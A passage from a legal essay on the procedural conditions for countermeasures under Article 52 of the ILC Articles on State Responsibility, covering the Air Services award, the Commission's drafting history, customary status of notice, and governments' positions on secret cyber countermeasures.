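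The award gives more support to the requirement of an offer to negotiate, but it only recommends what the Commission made a general precondition in Article 52. The tribunal said that countermeasures "should" be accompanied by a genuine effort at settlement, and it counted the American offer of a quicker procedure in the United States' favour. It did not hold that countermeasures without an offer would have been unlawful. Its one firm condition was that the state taking countermeasures must expedite the arbitration, and this applied to states that already had an arbitration clause.

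Article 52 matches the Air Services award most closely on pending proceedings. According to the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2646th meeting* (2000), Crawford said the rule on suspending countermeasures during litigation came partly from the award, although Article 52(3) is stricter than the award about measures already in force.

The award is modest evidence of general law because it was an advisory opinion about a flight ban that never began, although all three arbitrators agreed on the result. Paul Reuter, the arbitrator chosen by France, accepted the legal analysis but seriously doubted that the American measures were proportionate. The award still became influential quickly. In 1979 Congress wrote the Board's retaliatory power into statute, and a Senate committee cited the award as upholding the American right to take proportional countermeasures. The tribunal's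 president, Riphagen, later wrote drafts for the Commission that included a three-month wait and would have restrained states more than the award did. The difference is understandable, because he had to apply the law as it stood in 1978 when he was an arbitrator but could propose improvements as a rapporteur.

### What counts as an offer

Article 52 does not specify an agenda, a place or the rank of the negotiators for the talks, but the Air Services case and the purpose of the rule support some conclusions about what is enough.

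An offer of arbitration can serve at least as well as an offer of talks. In the dispute over change of gauge, the United States first proposed arbitration rather than negotiation, and the two sides then negotiated the terms. An injured state that offers to let a third party judge its claim takes more risk than one that offers only talks, and the accused state gains more protection against a mistaken accusation.

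The offer may come with conditions. The American proposal assumed that Pan Am would keep flying until the award, which France was refusing to allow. The tribunal did not criticise this, and the parties eventually agreed on half the flights. A condition that the other side first concede everything is different, because it would leave only the timetable for compliance to discuss. An injured state may insist on its legal rights, but it should be prepared to discuss the facts, the form of reparation and how both sides will return to compliance.

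It also helps if the injured state explains the purpose of its countermeasure. The tribunal could not tell whether the United States meant its orders as simple economic reciprocity, as pressure for a faster settlement or as a warning to other countries. It doubted that the responsible officials had thought the question through, and found it understandable that France might have misunderstood Washington's intent. It saw such uncertainty as a source of suspicion and misjudged reactions. An offer that identifies the measure and states what would end it reduces that danger and gives the other government something definite to answer.

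Since the tribunal described countermeasures as an encouragement to continue negotiating, the offer to negotiate should remain open after the measure starts. A government that offers talks, acts the next day and then refuses to meet has complied with the wording of Article 52 at most. The government must also identify itself when it makes the offer, because the responsible state cannot accept a proposal from an unknown sender.

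A general statement that the injured state is "always open to dialogue" may be enough to count as an offer to negotiate if the two governments are already exchanging notes about the breach, because both will understand what it refers to. It is probably not enough if it comes in a speech that does not mention the dispute.

### Whether talks have to be tried first

France argued in 1978 that direct negotiations had to be exhausted first. The United States issued its first order five days after proposing arbitration, before France had replied. By the time the flight ban was due to begin, the proposal was ten weeks old and France had long since accepted arbitration in principle. The tribunal approved the American conduct as a whole, so in its view an injured state may act without waiting for talks to fail, or even to start.

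The Commission considered a stricter rule. Under the compromise that Crawford presented in July 2000, the injured state could at first take only provisional measures to preserve its rights. It could move to full countermeasures if negotiations had not resolved the dispute within a reasonable time. In his example, the state might first forbid the removal of assets from its territory and later sequestrate them, or take them into its control. It could never confiscate them, because that would be irreversible. The proposal would have protected a state willing to negotiate, but someone would have had to decide which measures were provisional and when a reasonable time had passed. The final text dropped the two stages and the reasonable period. It requires the injured state to offer negotiations, but not to complete them.

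Even so, an offer should leave some time for a reply, for the same reason that a first demand should. The two governments had argued for weeks before the American orders of May 1978, and the more damaging order left another six weeks for a settlement.

A treaty can set stricter procedural conditions than Article 52. The Air Services tribunal made its general rule subject to special obligations under particular treaties, so two states may agree that neither will take countermeasures until a consultation period has ended. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties also sets stricter conditions for suspending a treaty for breach. A state must normally notify the other parties and wait at least three months, and if one of them objects, they must seek a peaceful solution. A countermeasure leaves the treaty in force, which makes a shorter procedure easier to justify.

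### The problem of a state that stalls

A duty to negotiate can favour the state that broke the law, because while talks continue that state keeps the benefits of its breach and the injured state suffers the harm. The state in breach can prolong the talks by accepting every invitation, sending officials without authority to settle, and asking for another meeting. In the Air Services dispute, for example, Pan Am's aircraft stayed out of Paris after 3 May 1978, while Air France continued to fly to Los Angeles.

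Even an agreed procedure can be slow. Article X of the 1946 agreement allowed two months for each side to name an arbitrator and another month to agree on the third, after which either side could ask the President of the International Court to make the missing appointments. The tribunal could issue only an advisory report, which the parties had to use their best efforts to carry out. But the two governments signed an agreement for a binding decision on the main question within ten weeks of the American proposal, and had the award five months later.

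According to Damrosch, France attributed this speed to coercion, complaining that American pressure had forced it to accept an accelerated timetable, interim flights, arbitration before Pan Am had exhausted its remedies in the French courts, and a ruling that would be binding on Pan Am's rights but only advisory on the American measures. The United States answered that these concessions were illusory. France had never asked for a different division between binding and advisory rulings, and the tribunal later held that Pan Am did not have to go through the French courts first. Even so, the parties signed the agreement on the eve of the flight ban, which suggests that the deadline had some effect, although France had accepted the principle of arbitration almost two months earlier.

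The objection about stalling is strong against a rule that makes countermeasures wait until talks have failed. Crawford rejected such a rule for this reason, citing the Air Services award in support. The objection is much weaker against Article 52 as adopted, because a responsible state cannot block countermeasures simply by agreeing to talk. The injured state loses only the time needed for a reply, and the exception for urgent measures covers some cases where even that delay would be too long.

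The opposite risk is more serious, because a powerful state can make an offer it does not mean, apply pressure at once, and then dictate terms. According to the casebook notes, many Commission members from developing countries feared that countermeasures would let powerful states put economic and political pressure on weaker ones, which could not realistically respond in kind. France was in a better position than most. It had a large airline market of its own, and it warned Washington that the American measures would create a second dispute, over their legality and over compensation. A small state that depends on the injured state's market might have to accept whatever that state proposed, even if the terms went beyond what the injured state was legally entitled to.

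Article 52 gives the state receiving the offer little protection when the offer is made, since nobody checks whether it is sincere. A court that later reviews the countermeasure can judge sincerity by how the injured state behaved once the other side agreed to talk. The United States sent its lawyers to three rounds of meetings, accepted half the flights it had asked for, and gave up its orders when it signed the agreement. That record is much better evidence of a sincere offer than the wording of a diplomatic note.

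## Notice of the decision, and whether customary law requires it

A state that has received a demand and an offer of talks knows what it is accused of and how it might settle the dispute, but it may not know that the injured state has decided to act. Article 52(1)(b) therefore also requires the injured state to notify it of "any decision to take countermeasures".

The notice gives the wrongdoer information that the demand does not. In the earlier example, two states have a treaty that lets each side's airlines land at the other's airports. In its demand, the injured state asks the wrongdoer to readmit its airlines and pay for their losses. A government that has received only the demand may assume that the injured state will do no more than send diplomatic notes. Once notified that its own airlines are about to lose their landing rights, it can weigh complying against losing those rights.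 According to the Commission's commentary, the rule exists because countermeasures can have serious consequences and the target should therefore have a chance to reconsider.

A state that gives notice tells the responsible state that it has decided to take countermeasures. The International Law Commission's report on its 2000 session noted a suggestion that the demand itself should leave the responsible state in no doubt about the seriousness of the implications. But even a firm demand doesn't show that the sender has decided to act, because the sender is still free to do nothing, and governments send many stern demands that they never follow up.

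### What the notice must say, and when

Article 52 begins with the words "Before taking countermeasures", so announcing a countermeasure as it takes effect is too late, unless the exception for urgent cases applies. The order of the demand and the notice matters less, since the Commission accepts that a state may send both at the same time. The state could therefore use a single letter to name the breach, ask for a remedy, announce the countermeasure and propose talks.

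An injured state that sends such a letter will have decided on countermeasures before hearing any answer to its demand. It can avoid this problem by making the decision conditional. If the letter announces that landing rights will end on 1 June unless the other state has readmitted the airlines by then, the recipient learns of a real decision and can still stop it from taking effect.

The Articles set no minimum time between the notice and the measure. Notice is meant to let a government reconsider, so the interval should be long enough for it to make a decision. A few hours' notice on a Sunday would come before the measure but would hardly give the government that chance. The United States gave France six weeks' warning of the ban on the Los Angeles flights, and the two governments used the time to negotiate an arbitration agreement.

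The changes in wording are the best evidence of how specific the notice must be. France proposed that the injured state should notify the other state of "the nature of the countermeasures it intends to take". Crawford (2000), in *Third report on State responsibility*, adopted most of the French proposal but shortened this phrase to "the countermeasures it intends to take", which is if anything more demanding. One objection during the Commission's debate was that telling the responsible state exactly what was coming could be counterproductive. The drafting committee's August 2000 text referred only to "any decision to take countermeasures", and Article 52 kept those words.

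An injured state can therefore argue that it need not name the measure, its date, or the assets or companies it will affect. A letter saying that the state has decided to take countermeasures over the closure of the airports would fit the wording. But a state that receives so little detail can't estimate how much the countermeasure will harm it, so it has little basis for reconsidering its conduct. The argument for secrecy is good for details that would help the target escape the measure, such as which bank accounts the injured state will freeze. It is weaker for the general area the measure will affect, and a careful government would at least indicate what kind of obligation it means to suspend.

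A statement that "all options remain open" is not notice, because it reports no decision. The phrase "any decision" suggests that a state that escalates must give notice again. For example, notice of a flight ban would not cover a later freeze of central bank assets.

### The drafts of 1992 and 1996

The Commission's early drafts mainly required the injured state to try peaceful means first. Arangio-Ruiz's draft article 12, which the Commission debated in June 1992, referred to "all the amicable settlement procedures available". Read literally, the phrase could oblige a state to attempt mediation, conciliation and arbitration in turn while the breach went on.

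According to the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2277th meeting* (1992), one member, Barboza, doubted what the phrase meant and wanted to replace "all the" with "any". He thought that reprisals would always be a fact of international life, and that detailed conditions were the only safeguard the law could offer smaller and weaker states. But he observed that a state might take a countermeasure to bring about a settlement procedure, which he could accept if the procedure then examined whether the countermeasure was lawful. A rule requiring the state to finish the procedure first would exclude this use.

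In 1996 the Commission adopted a complete draft "on first reading" and sent it to governments for comment. Article 48 of that draft required the injured state to negotiate before taking countermeasures, but did not expressly require it to give notice of them. A state could take "interim measures of protection" without negotiating first if it needed them to preserve its rights. The commentary on that draft explained the difference between interim measures and full countermeasures by contrasting the temporary detention of property with its confiscation, and the suspension of a licence with its revocation.

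Crawford considered Article 48 by far the most controversial of the four articles on countermeasures. The Commission's members all agreed that states should pursue peaceful means, but disagreed over how far this should be a precondition for countermeasures. A wrongdoing state can drag out negotiations, and some of the most easily reversed measures, such as freezing assets, work only if the injured state takes them promptly.

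The 1996 draft also allowed a state targeted by countermeasures to take the injured state to binding arbitration, but gave the injured state no matching right to insist on arbitration instead of taking countermeasures. Crawford objected that this favoured the state assumed to have broken the law. The Commission provisionally dropped the link between countermeasures and arbitration in 1999, but still had to decide what the injured state should do on its own before acting.

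### What governments objected to

The United Kingdom and the United States objected most sharply to the 1996 text. The British government called the duty to negotiate first "a novel and unjustified restraint upon States" and "impractical and utopian in the fast-moving modern world". It wanted to delete all four detailed articles on countermeasures and keep only the short one that lists countermeasures among the circumstances precluding wrongfulness. The United States argued that the mandatory system of conditions in Article 48 had no basis in customary law and should at least be moved to an optional protocol. In its view, custom allowed countermeasures before and during negotiations.

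Germany thought it "quite unreasonable" to expect an injured state to hold back from peaceful countermeasures until it had exhausted every friendly means of settlement. Japan thought there was no time to negotiate when the aim was to restore the earlier situation quickly, but would have let the injured state act only if the wrongdoer had not responded specifically to its proposal within a reasonable time. Ireland accepted that a state should normally negotiate, but doubted that the Commission could impose anything wider.

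Several of these governments also criticized the exception for interim measures. Germany feared that states would use the new category to get around the traditional limits on reprisals. The United States asked whether such measures would be unlawful without the earlier breach. If they would be lawful anyway, the clause was unnecessary, and if not, it was unclear what the term covered.

Other governments wanted the precondition, or something stricter. The Czech Republic valued it because it made premature countermeasures less likely, and Austria and France also favoured negotiation first. Argentina thought the law merely tolerated countermeasures. Denmark, writing for the Nordic countries, proposed allowing them only after the wrongdoer had refused an offer of amicable settlement, including binding third-party settlement. It listed "appropriate and timely communication" of the intention to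 take countermeasures as a separate condition.

These comments are not strong evidence against a notice requirement, because the text before the governments contained no notice clause. The critics rejected compulsory negotiation and the arbitration that came with it. A government can refuse to negotiate first and still accept that it should announce countermeasures before taking them. The comments are better evidence for the demand requirement, since the United States and Germany distinguished it from prior negotiation and accepted it as part of customary law.

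### How the notice entered the text

The French proposal added notice to the draft. An injured state would have to submit a reasoned request, notify the other state of the nature of its countermeasures and agree to negotiate. From the date of the notification, it could provisionally apply the countermeasures necessary to preserve its rights. A government worried that bank deposits would disappear could therefore have given notice and frozen the accounts on the same day, losing little of the advantage of surprise.

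Crawford thought this struck the balance elegantly. He replied to the governments that wanted talks to finish first that such a rule would encourage "delay and prevarication", and to those that would have said nothing about countermeasures that balanced rules were more likely than silence to control excesses. He agreed with the critics that the term "interim measures of protection" was confusing because it sounded like a court order, but he thought the distinction behind it was sensible.

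He also offered the Commission a fallback in a footnote. It would have dropped notice and negotiation and required only a demand that the responsible state had failed or refused to meet.

The notice requirement was also nearly dropped during the debate that summer. Besides the objection about revealing the exact measures, one view was that notice before negotiations was premature, since the injured state would be announcing pressure before it knew whether it needed any. Another suggestion was to make the offer of talks part of giving notice. In his concluding remarks, Crawford agreed to delete the notice clause, but the text that the drafting committee completed in August 2000 included it again, in the same paragraph as the offer to negotiate. The International Law Commission's report doesn't explain the change, but joining the two duties matched the second suggestion.

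The August text also barred a state from taking countermeasures, apart from "provisional and urgent" measures, while negotiations were going on in good faith and without undue delay. This new restriction partly answered a complaint in the debate that the draft dealt with the good faith of the responsible state but not that of the injured state. On that view, an injured state whose offer of talks had been accepted should no longer be free to act alone. The restriction was hard to reconcile with the Air Services award, which had refused to prohibit countermeasures during talks.

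The International Law Commission's final text dropped the restriction but kept the requirements to give notice and offer to negotiate. In the record printed with the Commission's *2683rd meeting* (2001), a member recalls that Crawford acknowledged in his fourth report that the distinction between urgent and definitive countermeasures did not correspond with existing law.

| Text | Notice of countermeasures | Negotiation | What the state may do sooner |
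|---|---|---|---|
| First-reading draft, 1996 | No express duty | Must negotiate first | "Interim measures of protection" |
| Crawford's proposal, 2000 | Of the countermeasures it intends to take | Must agree to talks, and wait a reasonable time for a result | Provisional countermeasures from the date of notice |
| Drafting committee, August 2000 | Of any decision to take countermeasures | Must offer talks, and hold back while they continue in good faith | Provisional and urgent countermeasures |
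| Article 52, 2001 | Of any decision to take countermeasures | Must offer talks, but need not await the outcome | Urgent countermeasures |

The Commission kept the notice clause in the compromise even though it had set out to bring the article substantially into line with the Air Services award and the Danube judgment, neither of which makes notice a condition. The clause seems to have been kept because it required much less of the injured state than the restriction the Commission gave up.

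Article 52(2) allows a state taking urgent countermeasures to skip the notice and the offer to negotiate but, on its wording, not the demand. Leaving the demand out of the exception looks deliberate, because the August 2000 text had the same structure, with the demand in its own paragraph and the exception applying only to the next one, on notice and talks. So even in an emergency, the text requires the injured state to call for compliance first, although it may do so immediately before it acts.

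### Whether each duty is customary law

The demand has the firmest basis. Dias concludes that states, tribunals and writers have widely accepted it, at least in principle, and that the governments that now question it in urgent cases have not produced enough practice to change the law. That seems right, since the Danube judgment states the requirement, older practice mostly conforms to it, and even strong critics of the Commission's procedure accepted it in the 1990s.

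Notice has no comparable authority, since neither the *Naulilaa* award nor the Danube judgment mentions it as a condition. Dias lists notification among the conditions that tribunals have identified and cites the Air Services award for it, but the passage she cites concerns a genuine effort to resolve the dispute. She finds nothing in this or other cases to suggest that notice and the offer to negotiate must come before countermeasures.

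Later decisions have not settled the question. Two tribunals ruled on Mexico's tax on sweetened drinks, in Archer Daniels Midland (2007) and Corn Products (2008), but Dias cites them on proportionality and the rights of third parties, not on notice. She also observes that neither state practice nor case law has developed the conditions for countermeasures in detail, and that recent writing on them is scarce.

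Summarizing its rules in the draft commentary of July 2001, the International Law Commission (2001) wrote that a demand must precede countermeasures and that an offer to negotiate must accompany them. The summary omits notice, and "accompany" is looser than the "before" in Article 52. The Commission also described the Articles as both codification and progressive development, so their adoption doesn't show that the notice clause was already customary law.

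Dias lists statements made between 1992 and 2001 against a strict duty of prior notice and negotiation. The later ones carry more weight here because by the autumn of 2000 governments had a text with a notice clause to respond to. The states she cites from that autumn include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Italy, Chile and Egypt, which weakens any suggestion that only the most powerful states opposed the rule. However, Dias groups notice with negotiation, so a government that rejected the pair may have objected to only one of them.

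Some governments also argued that a compulsory offer to negotiate would take away a state's freedom to choose among peaceful means of settlement. This objection has some force against the 1996 text, which set a fixed procedure. It has little force against a duty merely to propose talks, because the parties could still agree on mediation or a court, and none against a duty to give notice, because notice is not a means of settlement.

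Dias proposes that an injured state should normally give notice and offer talks before taking countermeasures, but she allows a wide exception. The state may omit both, even without urgency, if they would defeat the purpose of the countermeasure and the two states can still settle the dispute peacefully afterwards. She has in mind cases such as genocide or environmental harm, where the damage is done and nothing is urgent, but the wrongdoer will not negotiate. She adds that a state that has ignored a demand may already have shown it is unwilling to talk.

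Her exception goes too far as a reading of the Articles, because Article 52(2) requires urgency and the exception does not. It is more plausible as a description of custom, where the Article's wording is only evidence of the rule. The first condition is still a problem, because almost any countermeasure works better without warning, so a state could nearly always claim that notice would defeat its purpose. The examples don't quite fit either, since an unwillingness to negotiate is a reason not to wait for talks, but hardly a reason not to announce the measure.

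#### Evidence on the other side

The view that customary law requires notice has some support. In their statements on cyber operations, several governments say that urgency can remove the duty to notify, which implies that the duty otherwise exists. Legislation can also require the steps that come before countermeasures. The main example is the European Union's Anti-Coercion Instrument, a regulation in force since December 2023, which Dias calls a rare case of explicit reliance on countermeasures. It lets the EU respond when a foreign state's economic coercion violates the customary rule against intervention in other states' affairs.

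The Instrument sets out a series of open steps. The European Commission examines the foreign measure, normally within four months. The Council, in which the member governments sit, then decides whether the measure amounts to economic coercion. If it does, the Commission asks the foreign government to stop and gives it an opportunity for consultations. The EU takes response measures only if these steps have not ended the coercion within a reasonable time. By then, the foreign government will have received a demand, an offer of talks and a good deal of warning.

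Governments have also warned that the Instrument might be used. In July 2025, during the dispute over American tariffs, President Macron of France urged the EU to prepare countermeasures that included it. In January 2026, after President Trump had threatened several European countries with tariffs over Greenland, Macron called for the EU to activate it. Trump withdrew that threat within days. Such calls gave the United States a reason to reconsider, much as notice would, but they weren't notice under Article 52 because the EU had not decided anything.

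The Instrument is limited evidence of custom. The EU may have chosen these steps to keep 27 governments together, or to leave room for a deal, without thinking that international law required them. The Instrument also deals with economic pressure, where the target of a countermeasure can rarely escape it by acting quickly.

#### The likely position

On this evidence, the notice requirement was probably progressive development when the Commission adopted it in 2001, and it has gained some support since without clearly becoming law. If it does become customary law, the states that objected throughout its formation may still be exempt, as persistent objectors generally are. The requirement to offer negotiations has a somewhat stronger legal basis, because UN members already have to seek peaceful settlement of their disputes and the Air Services tribunal expected a genuine effort from any state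 taking countermeasures. But custom does not clearly require a state to make the offer before it takes countermeasures.

A court applying only customary law would therefore probably reject a countermeasure taken without any demand, but it would be less likely to reject one only because the state gave no notice. It could still consider the lack of notice when deciding the measure's purpose, because a state that wanted compliance would normally have had good reason to announce the measure in advance.

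## Whether a countermeasure may be kept secret

Keeping a countermeasure secret goes further than omitting prior notice, because a state that acts covertly usually hopes never to acknowledge what it did, even afterwards. This raises a further legal problem. A countermeasure is meant to make the other state comply, and a government can hardly respond to something it does not know about. Governments have discussed this problem mainly in relation to cyber operations, in which an injured state may break into a foreign computer system and want to keep its methods secret.

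### Four things a state may hide

A government may want to hide that anything happened, for instance by disabling a server in a way that looks like an ordinary fault. It may let the target discover the sabotage but hide who carried it out. It may hide when and how it will act. Or it may admit the operation without stating its legal basis, so that the target does not know which breach it has to end.

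Article 52(1) lets the injured state keep the timing and means of a countermeasure secret, since it only has to give notice of its decision to take countermeasures. *Countermeasures in Cyberspace* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2024) supports this reading. Its four authors, two from Chinese and two from European universities, disagree on several other points but accept that the injured state need not say which measure it intends, even if a specific notice might work better.

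The injured state cannot hide the legal ground for a countermeasure from the target, because a valid demand already identifies the wrongful conduct and claims that it violates an obligation. In their official positions on cyber operations, however, the Czech Republic says that an injured state need not disclose its evidence, and Canada says that it need not supply the detail a court would want. Norway would tell the responsible state its grounds for attribution (the finding that a particular state is behind an act), but would withhold technical details that could reveal how it detects intrusions.

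It is less clear whether a state may hide that it carried out a countermeasure, or that anything happened at all, because all the duties in Article 52(1) arise before the measure. The injured state has to identify itself when it sends the demand and the notice, but Article 52(1) does not require it to confirm afterwards that it caused a particular failure. Suppose a government gives notice on Monday and crashes the other state's customs computers on Thursday. The other state will probably guess why, though it may not if the crash looks routine. The first government has met the requirements of Article 52(1) even if it never mentions the crash. Any objection to its silence has to rest on another rule, chiefly the requirement in Article 49 that a countermeasure aim to induce compliance.

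Secrecy from the public is a much smaller problem. Article 52 requires the injured state to inform only the responsible state, so a confidential diplomatic note is enough. A government can therefore follow the procedure privately if it fears that a public accusation would provoke retaliation.

### What governments have said about cyber operations

The Cyber Law Toolkit (2024), an online reference from a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, collects governments' official positions on countermeasures in cyberspace. Most governments that discuss prior notice allow some exceptions to it. The exceptions vary in scope, and only some also cover the requirement to make a prior demand.

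Britain claims one of the widest exceptions to the notice requirement. In a May 2018 speech, the Attorney General, Jeremy Wright, praised the International Law Commission's work on countermeasures but disagreed that Britain must always give prior notification when it responds to a covert cyber intrusion. In his view, international law could not rightly require a state to expose highly sensitive capabilities in order to defend itself.

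The UK government widened this exception in June 2021. Its statement defines "prior notice" to include a call on the responsible state to comply, so the exception now covers the demand as well. It also covers any countermeasure that depends on covert cyber capabilities, whatever breach provoked it. On that wording, Britain could answer an unlawful trade measure with a covert cyber operation and no warning. But the statement says only that notice "may not" be obligatory in such cases, and it requires any decision to act without notice to be necessary and proportionate to the purpose of inducing compliance.

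The American position has changed more gradually. In 2016 the State Department's legal adviser, Brian Egan, said that the law generally requires a demand, and that what counts as sufficient depends on the circumstances. In 2020 the Pentagon's general counsel, Paul Ney, said that the traditional view requires prior notice, but that states disagreed about whether secrecy or urgency could excuse a state from giving it. The US position submitted to the UN in 2021 allows a state to omit the demand when urgent countermeasures are necessary to preserve its rights. This closely follows the wording of Article 52(2), which does not mention the demand.

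In 2021, Switzerland and Italy both kept the demand and the notice as the general rule but allowed exceptions when a state has to act immediately. Switzerland also expects the injured state to announce which measures it is planning, and is stricter than Article 52 in this respect. Costa Rica allowed a broader exception in July 2023. It treats the demand, the notice and the offer to negotiate as customary law, but lets a state omit all three if they would defeat the purpose of the countermeasure.

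Dias lists these five governments as the ones that would sometimes drop the demand, and says their exception is for urgent cases. That is accurate for the United States, Switzerland and Italy. Costa Rica does not mention urgency, and the British exception depends on whether the intrusion or the response is covert.

Other governments would relax only the notice requirement. Roy Schöndorf, speaking for Israel in December 2020, denied that states have an "absolute duty" to announce a cyber countermeasure in advance. He thought notice was more practical in international trade, where the other side can reconsider but cannot block the measure. In 2023, Denmark accepted procedural duties, including a duty to notify, but doubted that states could observe them in every cyber case. The Czech Republic took a stricter position in February 2024. It requires a demand and states no exception, allows a state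 to omit notice only in urgent cases, and requires that the injured state be able to attribute the breach before it acts.

| Government | What it would drop | In what circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, 2021 | Demand and notice | In response to covert cyber intrusion, or when the measure depends on covert cyber capabilities |
| United States, 2021 | Demand | When urgent measures are necessary to preserve its rights |
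| Switzerland, 2021 | Demand and notice | When a cyber operation requires an immediate response |
| Italy, 2021 | Demand and notice | When it must act at once to enforce its rights and prevent further damage |
| Costa Rica, 2023 | Demand, notice and offer to negotiate | When they would defeat the purpose of the measure |
| France, 2019 | Notice | In certain circumstances, to protect its rights |
| Netherlands, 2019 | Notice | When it must act at once to enforce its rights and prevent further damage |
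| Israel, 2020 | Notice | When an announcement would make a cyber measure ineffective |
| Norway, 2021 | Notice | When notice might reveal sensitive methods or prevent the measure from working |
| Sweden, 2022 | Notice | When urgent measures are needed to preserve its rights |
| Denmark, 2023 | Notice, and possibly other procedural duties | When compliance is not feasible in a cyber context |
| Czech Republic, 2024 | Notice | In urgent cases, to preserve its rights |
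| Austria, 2024 | Notice | In urgent cases |

The Dutch, Swedish, Austrian and Czech positions, and probably the French one, add nothing to the Articles, because Article 52(2) already excuses notice in urgent cases. Five governments go further by dropping the requirement of a prior demand. Britain, Norway, Israel and Costa Rica go further in a different way, by excusing notice when it would spoil the operation, even if the case is not urgent.

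Some governments have left the question open. Canada said in 2022 that state practice still had to define the scope of duties such as notification in cyberspace. Finland suggested in 2020 that some procedural requirements might need adjusting, because a state may not be able to attribute an operation until it is over. New Zealand's 2020 list of conditions for countermeasures includes neither a demand nor notice. Brazil, in 2021, doubted that the Commission's rules on countermeasures reflected customary law.

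The positions published in 2025 are divided in some of the same ways. In *Colombia's National Position on the Application of International Law in Cyberspace*, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Colombia (2025) expects states to seek a peaceful settlement first, although it says this duty is not absolute. It also wants an injured state to do everything necessary to identify the origin of an operation before taking countermeasures. Both points favour openness, since a state cannot try to settle a dispute without revealing that it has one. CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* covers the papers that Thailand, New Zealand and South Korea issued that year. One of the three states argues that anonymity in cyberspace often puts the injured state at a structural disadvantage, which may make countermeasures necessary. This argument supports allowing countermeasures in cyberspace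 but does not by itself justify keeping them secret.

### The argument for secrecy

The combined argument of these governments is roughly that notice would expose a capability the injured state has kept secret, and that the target, once warned, would defend itself, so the countermeasure would fail to achieve its purpose. In their view, the law cannot sensibly give states a remedy and then require them to make it ineffective.

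The argument that giving notice would expose the capability is weak if the notice is brief. A letter saying that a state has decided to take countermeasures reveals nothing about the software flaw the state will exploit. The operation itself puts the capability at greater risk, because the target can examine its damaged systems afterwards whether or not it received notice.

The demand can reveal more than the notice. If a state has just discovered a foreign intruder in its networks, complaining alerts the intruder, who may switch to methods that are harder to detect. The British exception for covert intrusions makes most sense in this situation. It makes much less sense once the two governments are already arguing about the intrusions, because a demand then reveals nothing new.

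Governments have better reason to fear that the target will defend itself. Schmitt (2014), in *"Below the Threshold" Cyber Operations*, imagines a state whose banks are under serious and unlawful cyber attack. It plans to respond by blocking electronic access to the wrongdoer's bank accounts. If it gives notice, the wrongdoer can move its money abroad or repair the weaknesses the operation would exploit.

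How much a warning helps the target state depends on what it reveals and how many possible targets there are. A government with thousands of computer systems cannot repair a flaw it does not know about, but it can disconnect its most valuable machines and watch the rest more closely. Where there is only one obvious target, even a vague notice may spoil the operation. But even if that operation depends on surprise, the injured state may be able to suspend payments or a trade concession instead, and those measures work just as well after a warning. To meet the British requirement of necessity, a state should have to consider such alternatives before it decides to act without notice.

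The last step in the argument confuses the purpose of a cyber operation, which may be to disable a server, with the purpose of a countermeasure, which is to make the responsible state comply. If the responsible state receives notice, strengthens its defences and also ends its breach, the planned operation has failed, but the injured state has what the law allowed it to seek. Notice defeats the purpose of the countermeasure only if the responsible state uses the warning to protect itself and continues the breach. That will sometimes happen, particularly with a government that has already ignored a demand, but the injured state cannot assume it in every case.

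Even at its strongest, this argument mostly supports delaying notice, because the target can no longer prevent the measure once it has taken effect. The target might still use an admission to trace and undo a measure in progress, so the injured state may need to choose carefully when to give notice. The European members of the group led by Chen and colleagues would let a state act without prior notice if notice would reveal sensitive methods, provided that it notifies the responsible state afterwards.

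They fit this exception into Article 52(2), which allows urgent measures to preserve a state's rights, by counting the right to take countermeasures among those rights. The Commission's commentary supports that reading of "rights". But the article still requires urgency, and the need to protect a sensitive method is not urgent if the method will be just as sensitive next month.

Governments and scholars also draw opposite conclusions from the fact that cyber attackers hide. France says urgent countermeasures are especially relevant in cyberspace because attackers conceal themselves and attacks are hard to trace. Schmitt thinks the same difficulty makes the procedure more useful, because an attacker may have faked another state's identity, or the state whose territory the attack comes from may not know about it. Schmitt has the better argument about the demand, since a wrongly accused state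 can respond by pointing out the mistake. France's argument is stronger once a state has made its demand and is confident of its attribution.

### Whether a hidden measure can induce compliance

The main objection to secret countermeasures comes from Article 49, which allows a state to take countermeasures only to induce the responsible state to comply with its obligations. Countermeasures put pressure on a government because the harm will continue until it complies. The government can respond to that pressure only if it knows that the harm is deliberate, which state is causing it and what that state wants.

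If the government thinks its server broke down, it will just replace it. If it recognises sabotage but suspects the wrong state, it may retaliate against a country that has done nothing. If it knows which state was responsible but not what the grievance is, it cannot tell which of several disputes it has to settle. But it can understand the pressure without having known in advance when the operation would come or how it would work.

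The Chinese members of the group led by Chen and colleagues make a version of this objection. They argue that the responsible state must be able to perceive even an urgent countermeasure, or it will have no motive to correct its conduct. They would therefore require notice at the same time as the measure or promptly afterwards. Dias does not make this argument about secrecy, but its legal consequence follows from her view that a countermeasure is unnecessary, and therefore unlawful, if it cannot bring about reparation or an end to the breach.

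Tribunals examine a countermeasure's purpose. According to Schmitt, the arbitrators in the 2007 Archer Daniels Midland case rejected Mexico's defence of its sweetener tax because Mexico had not imposed the tax to compel the United States to comply. Mexico had acted openly, and a government that hid its measure from the state it claimed to be persuading would find the same test harder to meet.

This objection applies even if customary law does not require notice. Governments dispute whether the notice clause, Article 52(1)(b), is customary law, but they generally accept that countermeasures must aim to induce compliance.

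Defenders of secrecy argue that some countermeasures work without persuading anyone. If a state shuts down the servers that another state is using to attack it, the attack stops, whether or not the attacker finds out who shut them down. The Netherlands gives an operation of this kind as an example of a cyber countermeasure. Dias argues that to "induce" compliance can include securing it by direct action, and several governments used such language in their comments on the Articles. She also points out that direct and indirect pressure are often hard to separate. For example, a state might restrict foreign assets both to put pressure on their owner and to stop the owner from using them in the breach.

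Dias's reading strains the text somewhat. A state whose servers have stopped working has not decided to comply, and it may resume the attack from other machines. It has also paid no reparation. Dias requires direct action to seek compliance and to meet all the other conditions for countermeasures. Her reading also covers only measures against whatever the responsible state is using to commit the breach. Secretly damaging something unconnected with the breach cannot end it directly, so the injured state would have to rely on persuasion.

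A different answer is that the target will often guess why the measure was taken. If a government has demanded an end to a series of intrusions and the intruders' equipment then fails, the intruders' superiors may understand why, even if nobody has claimed responsibility. Article 49 concerns the aim of the measure, so the injured state does not have to show that the target understood it. This answer is reasonable if the injured state expected and wanted the target to work out what had happened. It fails if the injured state tried to prevent that, for example by planting evidence that pointed to a criminal gang.

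Permanent secrecy also deprives a state of its legal defence. As the Cyber Law Toolkit explains, the injured state has the burden of proving that it met the conditions for countermeasures, and courts tend to ask for clear and convincing evidence. A government that will never acknowledge an operation cannot prove it was a countermeasure. If others trace the operation to the government, the operation will look like an unexplained breach, and the target may consider countermeasures of its own.

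### An open demand with a secret method

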